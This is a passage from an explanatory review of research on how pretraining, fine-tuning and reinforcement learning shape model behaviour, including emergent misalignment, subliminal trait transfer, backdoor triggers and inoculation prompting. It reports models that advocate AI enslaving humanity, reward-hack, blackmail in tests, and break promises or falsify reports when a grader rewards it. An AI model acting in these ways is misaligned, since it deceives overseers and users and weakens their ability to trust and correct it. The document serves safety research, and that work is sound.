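Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained few such dilemmas. The improvement on the second set of questions is encouraging, since Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for those questions. But the same language model wrote both sets in the same two-choice format, so this is only a limited test of behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, because pretraining is expensive.

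The added documents about well-behaved AIs lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Most of the reduction in misaligned choices did not require adding the documents from the start of pretraining. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the documents were spread throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time when about a tenth as many were added at the very end.

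### What survives post-training

Much of the difference between the models in *Alignment Pretraining* remained after fine-tuning on good examples and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, much as training on toxic posts had made toxicity easier to suppress.

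The effect mostly faded in a larger test from March 2026. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar in size to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of the same documents during midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. The model then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no safety training. The documents still made a small difference on the original two-choice questions. In realistic conversations, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did about as well as those trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however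 the AIs in them behaved.

Anthropic had more lasting results with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Claude should follow, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on a large set of these reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. The improvement in alignment from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The outcomes may differ because Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behaviour, or because its later training encouraged the same behaviour while OpenAI had left out safety training, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

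Midtraining documents can also influence which rule a model learns when its fine-tuning data fits more than one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this influence is, using models that assigned crews to trading ships by either following a charter of fairness rules or choosing the cheapest crew. A model with about 110 billion parameters first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these policies. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. In a second version, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the other policy.

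| Policy in the documents | Follows it after ambiguous examples | Follows it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 46% |

The documents determined which policy the model followed when the fine-tuning data fit both, but a few opposing examples were enough to override them. The effect also weakened when the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only some of the charter's rules. For the rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. In another model, documents about the charter raised compliance with it by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

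Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in an artificial task, and developers may have better methods than the published ones they used. But their results show how a change in behaviour can go unnoticed. After training on the 2% of opposing examples, the model now usually chose the cheapest crew, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

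## How narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change broad behaviour

In the shipping task of Baines and colleagues, 164 examples were enough to change how a model chose crews, but the model was tested on the same task. A small dataset can also change a model's answers on subjects the dataset never mentions. Pretraining has already given the model many general features, such as whether a text sounds like a malicious author wrote it. Gradient descent can fit new data by strengthening one of these features, which then affects everything else the model writes.

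### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AIs enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that they had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

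*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The answers in this educational version contained the same flawed code as before, so learning to write flawed code is not enough to cause the change. Depending on the request, the same code implies an author who is either sabotaging a user or helping a teacher.

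Other narrow datasets have similar effects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in a single domain, such as cybersecurity, and found that this could also cause misalignment in other domains. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misalignment appears more readily when the test prompts are structured like the fine-tuning prompts, and when they leave more room for a coherent harmful answer.

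Another language model usually grades the answers for misalignment, and *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, also counted as misaligned under this method after fine-tuning on several benign datasets. This is a good reason to read the answers behind a low misalignment rate, such as 2% or 3%. Grading errors are less of a problem for Betley and colleagues' main result, because their secure-code control was graded the same way and had a misalignment rate close to zero.

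### A persona from pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning on bad data. When they artificially strengthened features in the original model, the one they called the "toxic persona" feature pushed it most strongly towards misalignment.

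They trained the autoencoder on the pretrained base model, so they could check what the feature responded to before any fine-tuning. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, it responded most to those that tell the model to play a different character. The feature therefore seems to represent a kind of character with a consistent set of traits, rather than insecure code or any other single behaviour. This would explain why training on one of the character's behaviours brings out the others.

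In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in aligned models, and lowered them almost to their original levels in misaligned models. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

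The steering results are fairly strong evidence that the features affect behaviour. The search through web documents is weaker evidence about where the features came from, since a document can activate a feature without having helped create it. Retraining the model on data without villains would be a better test, but it would be expensive, and villains are so common in human writing that a filter would have to remove a lot of text.

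A competing explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives this explanation, and the suppressed safety features in Vetter and colleagues' models are consistent with it. However, OpenAI also found emergent misalignment in models that had no safety training, so erosion can't be the whole cause.

### Why the general solution is easier to reach

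In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examined why models trained on insecure code become broadly misaligned, when they could fit the data by learning only to sabotage code. They used a dataset of bad medical advice, which also makes models broadly misaligned, and tried to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not reliably work. They succeeded by penalising any change in the model's answers to non-medical questions.

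So a network can represent the narrow solution. But for weight changes of the same size, the general solution fitted the medical data better. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances to the weights raised its loss less. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it drifted back towards the general solution.

A toy calculation shows why small weight changes favour generality. Suppose the model's score for giving bad advice on a medical question is $a w_g + w_m$, where $w_g$ is the weight on a general bad-advice feature, $w_m$ is the weight on a feature specific to medicine, and $a$ is the amplification of the general feature. On other subjects, the score is just $a w_g$. If training has to raise the medical score from 0 to 1, the solution with the smallest weights is

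$$w_g = \frac{a}{a^2+1}, \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{a^2+1}.$$

The share of the change that transfers to other subjects is $a^2/(a^2+1)$. This is half if both features are equally available ($a=1$) and 90% if the general feature is three times as strong ($a=3$). For a linear model with squared error, gradient descent from zero reaches exactly this solution. Real networks are much more complicated, but the calculation shows that an available general feature is enough to cause this kind of generalisation, even if the model has no special bias towards evil.

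Changing the optimiser settings is unlikely to avoid the problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules and found none that fitted the narrow data at least as well while leaving the model better aligned. It tested them on only one model and one domain, so a schedule might still work elsewhere.

### Odd generalisation from harmless data

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's broad behaviour even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give the 19th-century names of 208 bird species. The model then often answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention.

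Another dataset consisted of 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact is harmless and true of many people. Fine-tuning on all of them made the model adopt Hitler's persona and give broadly misaligned answers. In both cases the model had learned from pretraining which properties tend to occur together, so fine-tuning on a few of them was enough to produce the others.

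A reviewer who checks data one example at a time could approve all 90 facts and miss the terrible effect of the dataset as a whole. Someone who read the whole list might notice whose biography it was. A reviewer would see that the bird names were old, but probably wouldn't predict that the model would start treating the telegraph as a recent invention.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case in which reading the training data would not reveal how it changes a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, they gave a "teacher" model a prompt saying that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%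 before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but about 10% of the student's answers to open questions were still misaligned.

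The trait mostly did not pass between models with different starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights, were an exception. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, since another capable model should have been able to pick it up. Including the sequences in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not transmit the preference either.

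The mathematics explains why shared weights matter. Let teacher and student both start at weights $w_0$, and let the teacher's training move it by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $w_0$, then with squared error the student moves by

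$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T,$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Under this approximation, the student can't move away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The result covers only one small step and gives no minimum size for the effect, so we can't use it to predict how many number sequences it takes to make a student favour owls.

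It also doesn't require the student to copy the teacher's trait exactly, because $\Delta_S$ usually points in a somewhat different direction from $\Delta_T$. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the teachers had favourite colours, including red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. Early in training, students of different teachers shifted in similar, broad ways, and more specific patterns appeared later. Students of the vermilion teacher ended up with larger gains for red and scarlet than for vermilion.

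It is unclear how general the effect is. Researchers have reproduced it in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If so, fine-tuning all the weights should be much less likely to produce the effect. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this for the GPT models, where the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

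Developers have a practical reason to record where their training data came from. Subliminal learning can occur when a new model is trained on text from an earlier version of the same model, and filtering the text for its visible content offers little protection. Text from an unrelated model is safer in this respect, but the new model can still learn whatever the text openly demonstrates.

### Inoculation prompting

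The educational control suggests that designers can prevent bad behaviour from spreading by adding an explanation for it to the training data. In this method, called inoculation prompting, each fine-tuning example includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious assistant". The designer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

It probably works through a useful form of gradient starvation. For a choice between two answers, an example pushes the model toward the training answer with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Because the instruction already accounts for most of the bad behaviour, there is less pressure to strengthen a general feature.

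Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a dataset whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost whenever it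 could.

Inoculation limits how far a behaviour spreads but does not remove it, and a prompt that resembles the training instruction may still elicit it. The designer must also know which trait to name. A 2026 paper on reward-seeking by Apollo Research and OpenAI describes the technique as a partial remedy, citing work by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation still led to undesirable generalisation.

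### Mixing in other data

OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions and found that emergent misalignment appeared only when the share of incorrect answers reached a threshold, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the subject. However, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

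Training on good data can also reverse misalignment. OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring a misaligned model's answers to these questions back to normal. This fits the explanation based on a single general feature, since a feature that is easy to strengthen should also be easy to weaken.

However, mixing good examples with bad ones may teach a model when to behave badly, if it can tell them apart. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the training answers were insecure when the request contained a trigger phrase and secure otherwise. The model seemed aligned on ordinary questions but became misaligned when the phrase was present. In tests without the trigger, the mixing would appear to have worked.

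### Scoring a dataset before training

Inoculation and mixing both work better if the designer knows what a dataset will do. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this in *Persona Vectors*. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, they prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and take the difference between the average internal activations. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $v$. The score for a dataset of $n$ prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$ is

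$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\bigr]\cdot v,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the answer that the model would have given by itself and $a$ is its average activation over an answer. A high score means that the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so fine-tuning will probably push the model in that direction.

The scores predicted well which datasets would increase evil, sycophancy or hallucination in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In real chat data, they also identified examples that strengthened the trait but that a language model had not flagged as problematic. Subtracting the model's own answer is important because a dataset with a lot of flattery can have no effect on a model that already flatters that much.

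The method's main weakness is that someone has to choose the traits in advance. A designer might well check for evil, but nobody would have prepared a vector for acting as if it were the 19th century. The method may also work poorly on number sequences, because the answers contain so little that could reveal the trait.

### Reinforcement learning and the grader

In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses tasks and a grader, the automated process that scores the outputs the model produces. Here too, the data don't fully determine what the model learns, because it could learn to do what the designer intended or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both give the same results in training as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, just as heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun.

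Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information that the model has absorbed in training and that influences its outputs. The method changes this information and measures the effect:

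1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The documents describe only these preferences, and never show AI models acting on them.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the style in question.

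The swap matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it. In early trials, this did happen. With the two preferences in conflict, siding with the grader means going against the user. If $R_1$ is the rate of a style when the grader prefers it and $R_2$ the rate when the user does, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

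To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the measure correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law on coding style. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on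 short programming problems, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

Coding style is a harmless choice, so they repeated the test with a choice about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the last column applies the formula above to these rates.

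| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the first condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The late checkpoint usually broke its promise anyway, and sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. An ordinary honesty test would be misleading for such a model, because it may behave well only when it expects its honesty to be graded.

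The size of the gap may be partly due to the choice of test, because the documents described situations much like the promise task. But both checkpoints learned from the same documents, so this similarity can't easily explain the difference between them.

Training a model to cheat had an even clearer effect. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the open model gpt-oss-120b learned reward hacking. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

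Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project, and Olmo has probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results can be right. But Olmo is easier for outsiders to study, since the evidence from o3 depends on checkpoints that only OpenAI and its partners can use.

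### Whether more varied training helps

The usual remedy for a shortcut is to train on more varied data. This worked for Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun because going right no longer earned the full reward on levels where they had moved the coin.

Reward-seeking is different, because a model that works out what the grader rewards will collect the coin wherever it is. Højmark and colleagues argue that expanding the training distribution may therefore fail to remove reward-seeking.

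Training in more varied environments might even encourage a model to reason about reward. *Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on a skill specific to the environment. In the toy model, training makes whichever kind earns more reward more common, and improves each kind in proportion to how often it is used. Practice in one environment also carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward has an advantage at the start and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, adding environments makes it more likely to dominate. The rarer this reasoning is before training, the more environments it takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

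Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more formal account called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about such changes have so far been qualitative, and measurements would let researchers test them.

A fixed training budget could strengthen the effect of variety, because adding environments leaves less practice for each. Suppose 100 units of training are divided equally among the environments. A specific skill improves only with practice in its own environment, while for a general strategy, each unit of practice in one environment also counts as half a unit in every other.

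| Environments | Practice for each specific skill | Effective practice for the general strategy, per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

With 100 environments, each specific skill has had hardly any practice, while the general strategy has lost only about half of its practice. The 50% transfer figure is invented, and the real one could be much lower. *Physics of RL* reports similar limits in its own model. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward, and this assumption is probably false.

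The same argument applies to other strategies besides reward-seeking. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well across environments, and so would careful reasoning or an accurate grasp of what users want. Variety favours all of them over narrow tricks. Diverse data in the grammar experiments also led models to learn a general rule, but did not ensure that it was the right one. Which general strategy a model learns may depend on how available each one is. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

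More varied training therefore helps only if the unwanted strategy sometimes loses reward. "Go right" loses reward once the coin moves, so adding levels with a moved coin helps. A perfect reward-seeker never loses reward, because the reward is the grader's own judgement. It scores the same as an honest model where the grader is right, and higher where the grader is wrong. Fixing the grader's mistakes removes that advantage, but the two models then score equally. Penalising long reasoning might favour the honest model, since working out what the grader will reward takes extra steps, but only on tasks where the model could have done well without them.

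## How accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift

Under many mild shifts, in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to within a percentage point or two. This does not work in cases where models get the same score in training but behave differently under shift, as a reward-seeking model and an honest one can.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to convolutional networks and transformers. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the models fell close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets. The line usually lay well below the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy under the shift, but the loss was largely predictable from their ID accuracy.

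The points form a straight line only after a change of scale called the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relationship is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

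Suppose the line has slope $a = 0.9$ and intercept $b = -0.5$. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a transformed accuracy of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.65, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 74% under shift.

| ID accuracy | Transformed | Transformed OOD | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.98 | 84% |
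| 99% | 2.33 | 1.59 | 94% |

On this line, a small gain in ID accuracy can come with a larger gain in OOD accuracy. For example, raising ID accuracy from 90% to 95% adds about nine points of OOD accuracy.

The next table gives the linear fit for some of the shifts Miller and colleagues tested. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
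|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
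| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The line fits the first four very closely. Miller and colleagues also count the wildlife photographs as a success, but that is generous for the models trained from scratch, because the line leaves almost half of their variation unexplained.

Changing a model's size, regularisation or training time moved it along the line relating in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but not off it. Training on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images, had the same effect. More data from the same source therefore improved OOD accuracy only as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models above the line, and effective robustness measures how far above it they are.

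However, being above the line does not always mean that a model is better. Suppose a ten-class model has 95% ID and 84% OOD accuracy. If it instead guesses at random on half of its inputs, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and about 47%. The hypothetical line predicts only 33% OOD accuracy at 52.5% ID accuracy, so the modified model is 14 points above it.

### A Gaussian explanation

Older theory limits the gap between ID and OOD accuracy based on the distance between the two distributions. This limit allows OOD accuracy to fall anywhere within a wide band, so it doesn't explain why OOD accuracy should follow a line when plotted against ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces this line.

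There are two equally common classes, $y = \pm 1$. Within each class, the inputs follow a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, centred on $y\mu$ and with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

so the probit transform simply recovers the fraction in brackets. The shift then replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the spread $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

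$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term is a classifier's distance from the line, which depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 100 dimensions, $\theta\cdot\Delta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ is typically about 0.1, and with 100,000 it is about 0.003.

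The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates this assumption. For example, if cows appear on grass in the training images but on sand in the test images, the data shift along exactly the direction that background-reliant networks use, so a network's loss of accuracy depends on how much weight it gives that direction. Pretraining can also violate the assumption, because the extra data may contain information about the shift.

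The model also assumes that the shift can change the size of the data's spread but not its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise that was equally strong in every direction gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93. The difference is good evidence for this part of the explanation. The theory predicts the line's position less well, since it implies an intercept of zero and the fitted intercepts are clearly negative on most of these datasets.

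### Estimating OOD accuracy from agreement

To use the line, a practitioner needs its slope and intercept, and measuring them directly takes labelled OOD data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that agreement between pairs of networks lay on a line when accuracy did, and only then, and that the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

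This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Train several networks on the same data, or save copies of one network at different points in its training.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on ID inputs and on unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to these rates and fit a line. If the pairs don't lie close to a line, the estimate is unreliable.
4. Measure each network's ID accuracy on labelled held-out data, and use the fitted line to predict its OOD accuracy.

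Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs, another pair agrees on 95% and 84%, and the other pairs fall on the line between them. This is the same line as in the earlier invented example, so a network with 90% ID accuracy should have about 74% OOD accuracy.

A refined version also uses how much each particular pair agrees. For networks $h$ and $h'$, write $A$ for the probit-transformed accuracy and $G$ for the probit-transformed agreement. Then

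$$\frac{A_{\text{OOD}}(h) + A_{\text{OOD}}(h')}{2} = G_{\text{OOD}}(h,h') + a\left(\frac{A_{\text{ID}}(h) + A_{\text{ID}}(h')}{2} - G_{\text{ID}}(h,h')\right).$$

Everything on the right side of the equation can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every network's OOD accuracy.

Baek and colleagues compared the refined version with several other methods. ATC sets a confidence threshold on ID data and estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds that threshold. DOC-Feat uses the change in average confidence between ID and OOD data. Plain agreement uses the OOD agreement rate as the estimate. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

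| Shifted test data | Agreement line | ATC | DOC-Feat | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| Camera traps | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

The advantage over ATC is small on the first four datasets, and ATC is better on ImageNet-V2. But ATC tended to fail for networks with low OOD accuracy, and it has no built-in check on whether its estimates are reliable. On the tissue slides and camera traps, agreement did not follow a line ($R^2$ of 0.23 and 0.42), so a practitioner would have known to distrust the agreement-based estimates.

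The check isn't perfect. On CIFAR-10.2, both lines fit the data almost exactly, but their slopes differ (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement). For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88% OOD accuracy, while the accuracy line predicts 84%.

Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and they matched only for neural networks, not for random forests or other classical methods. The method also depends on networks making different mistakes under shift. If every network labels animals by the background, the networks will agree about cows on sand as often as about cows on grass, and the method will wrongly predict no loss of accuracy.

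*ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods of predicting out-of-distribution performance, including one based on agreement. Most ranked performance well on synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur but generally failed on natural shifts.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

The need for models that make different mistakes is hard to meet with foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks, because copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share most of their features. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: new random starting weights for the last layer, a different data order, and a different random tenth of the data. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true OOD score. The image models were linear classifiers on top of CLIP, and the language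 models were small versions of GPT-2 and OPT.

| What differed between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's starting weights | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only randomizing the starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed too often on OOD inputs, so the estimates were too optimistic. Practitioners could easily make this mistake, because fine-tuning a model a few times with shuffled data seems like a reasonable way to get a varied set of models.

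Combining models from different families also worked for language tasks. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 fell on the same accuracy line, although they were pretrained on different text. With the families combined, the error on questions about Reddit posts was 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC. However, the comparison left out shifts on which agreement did not closely follow a line, and the method did not work for pretrained models without fine-tuning. The second limitation matters more now than in 2024, because people often prompt current models instead of fine-tuning them.

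### Where ID accuracy stops being informative

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception among the datasets that Miller and colleagues tested. The model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Neither averaging over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it.

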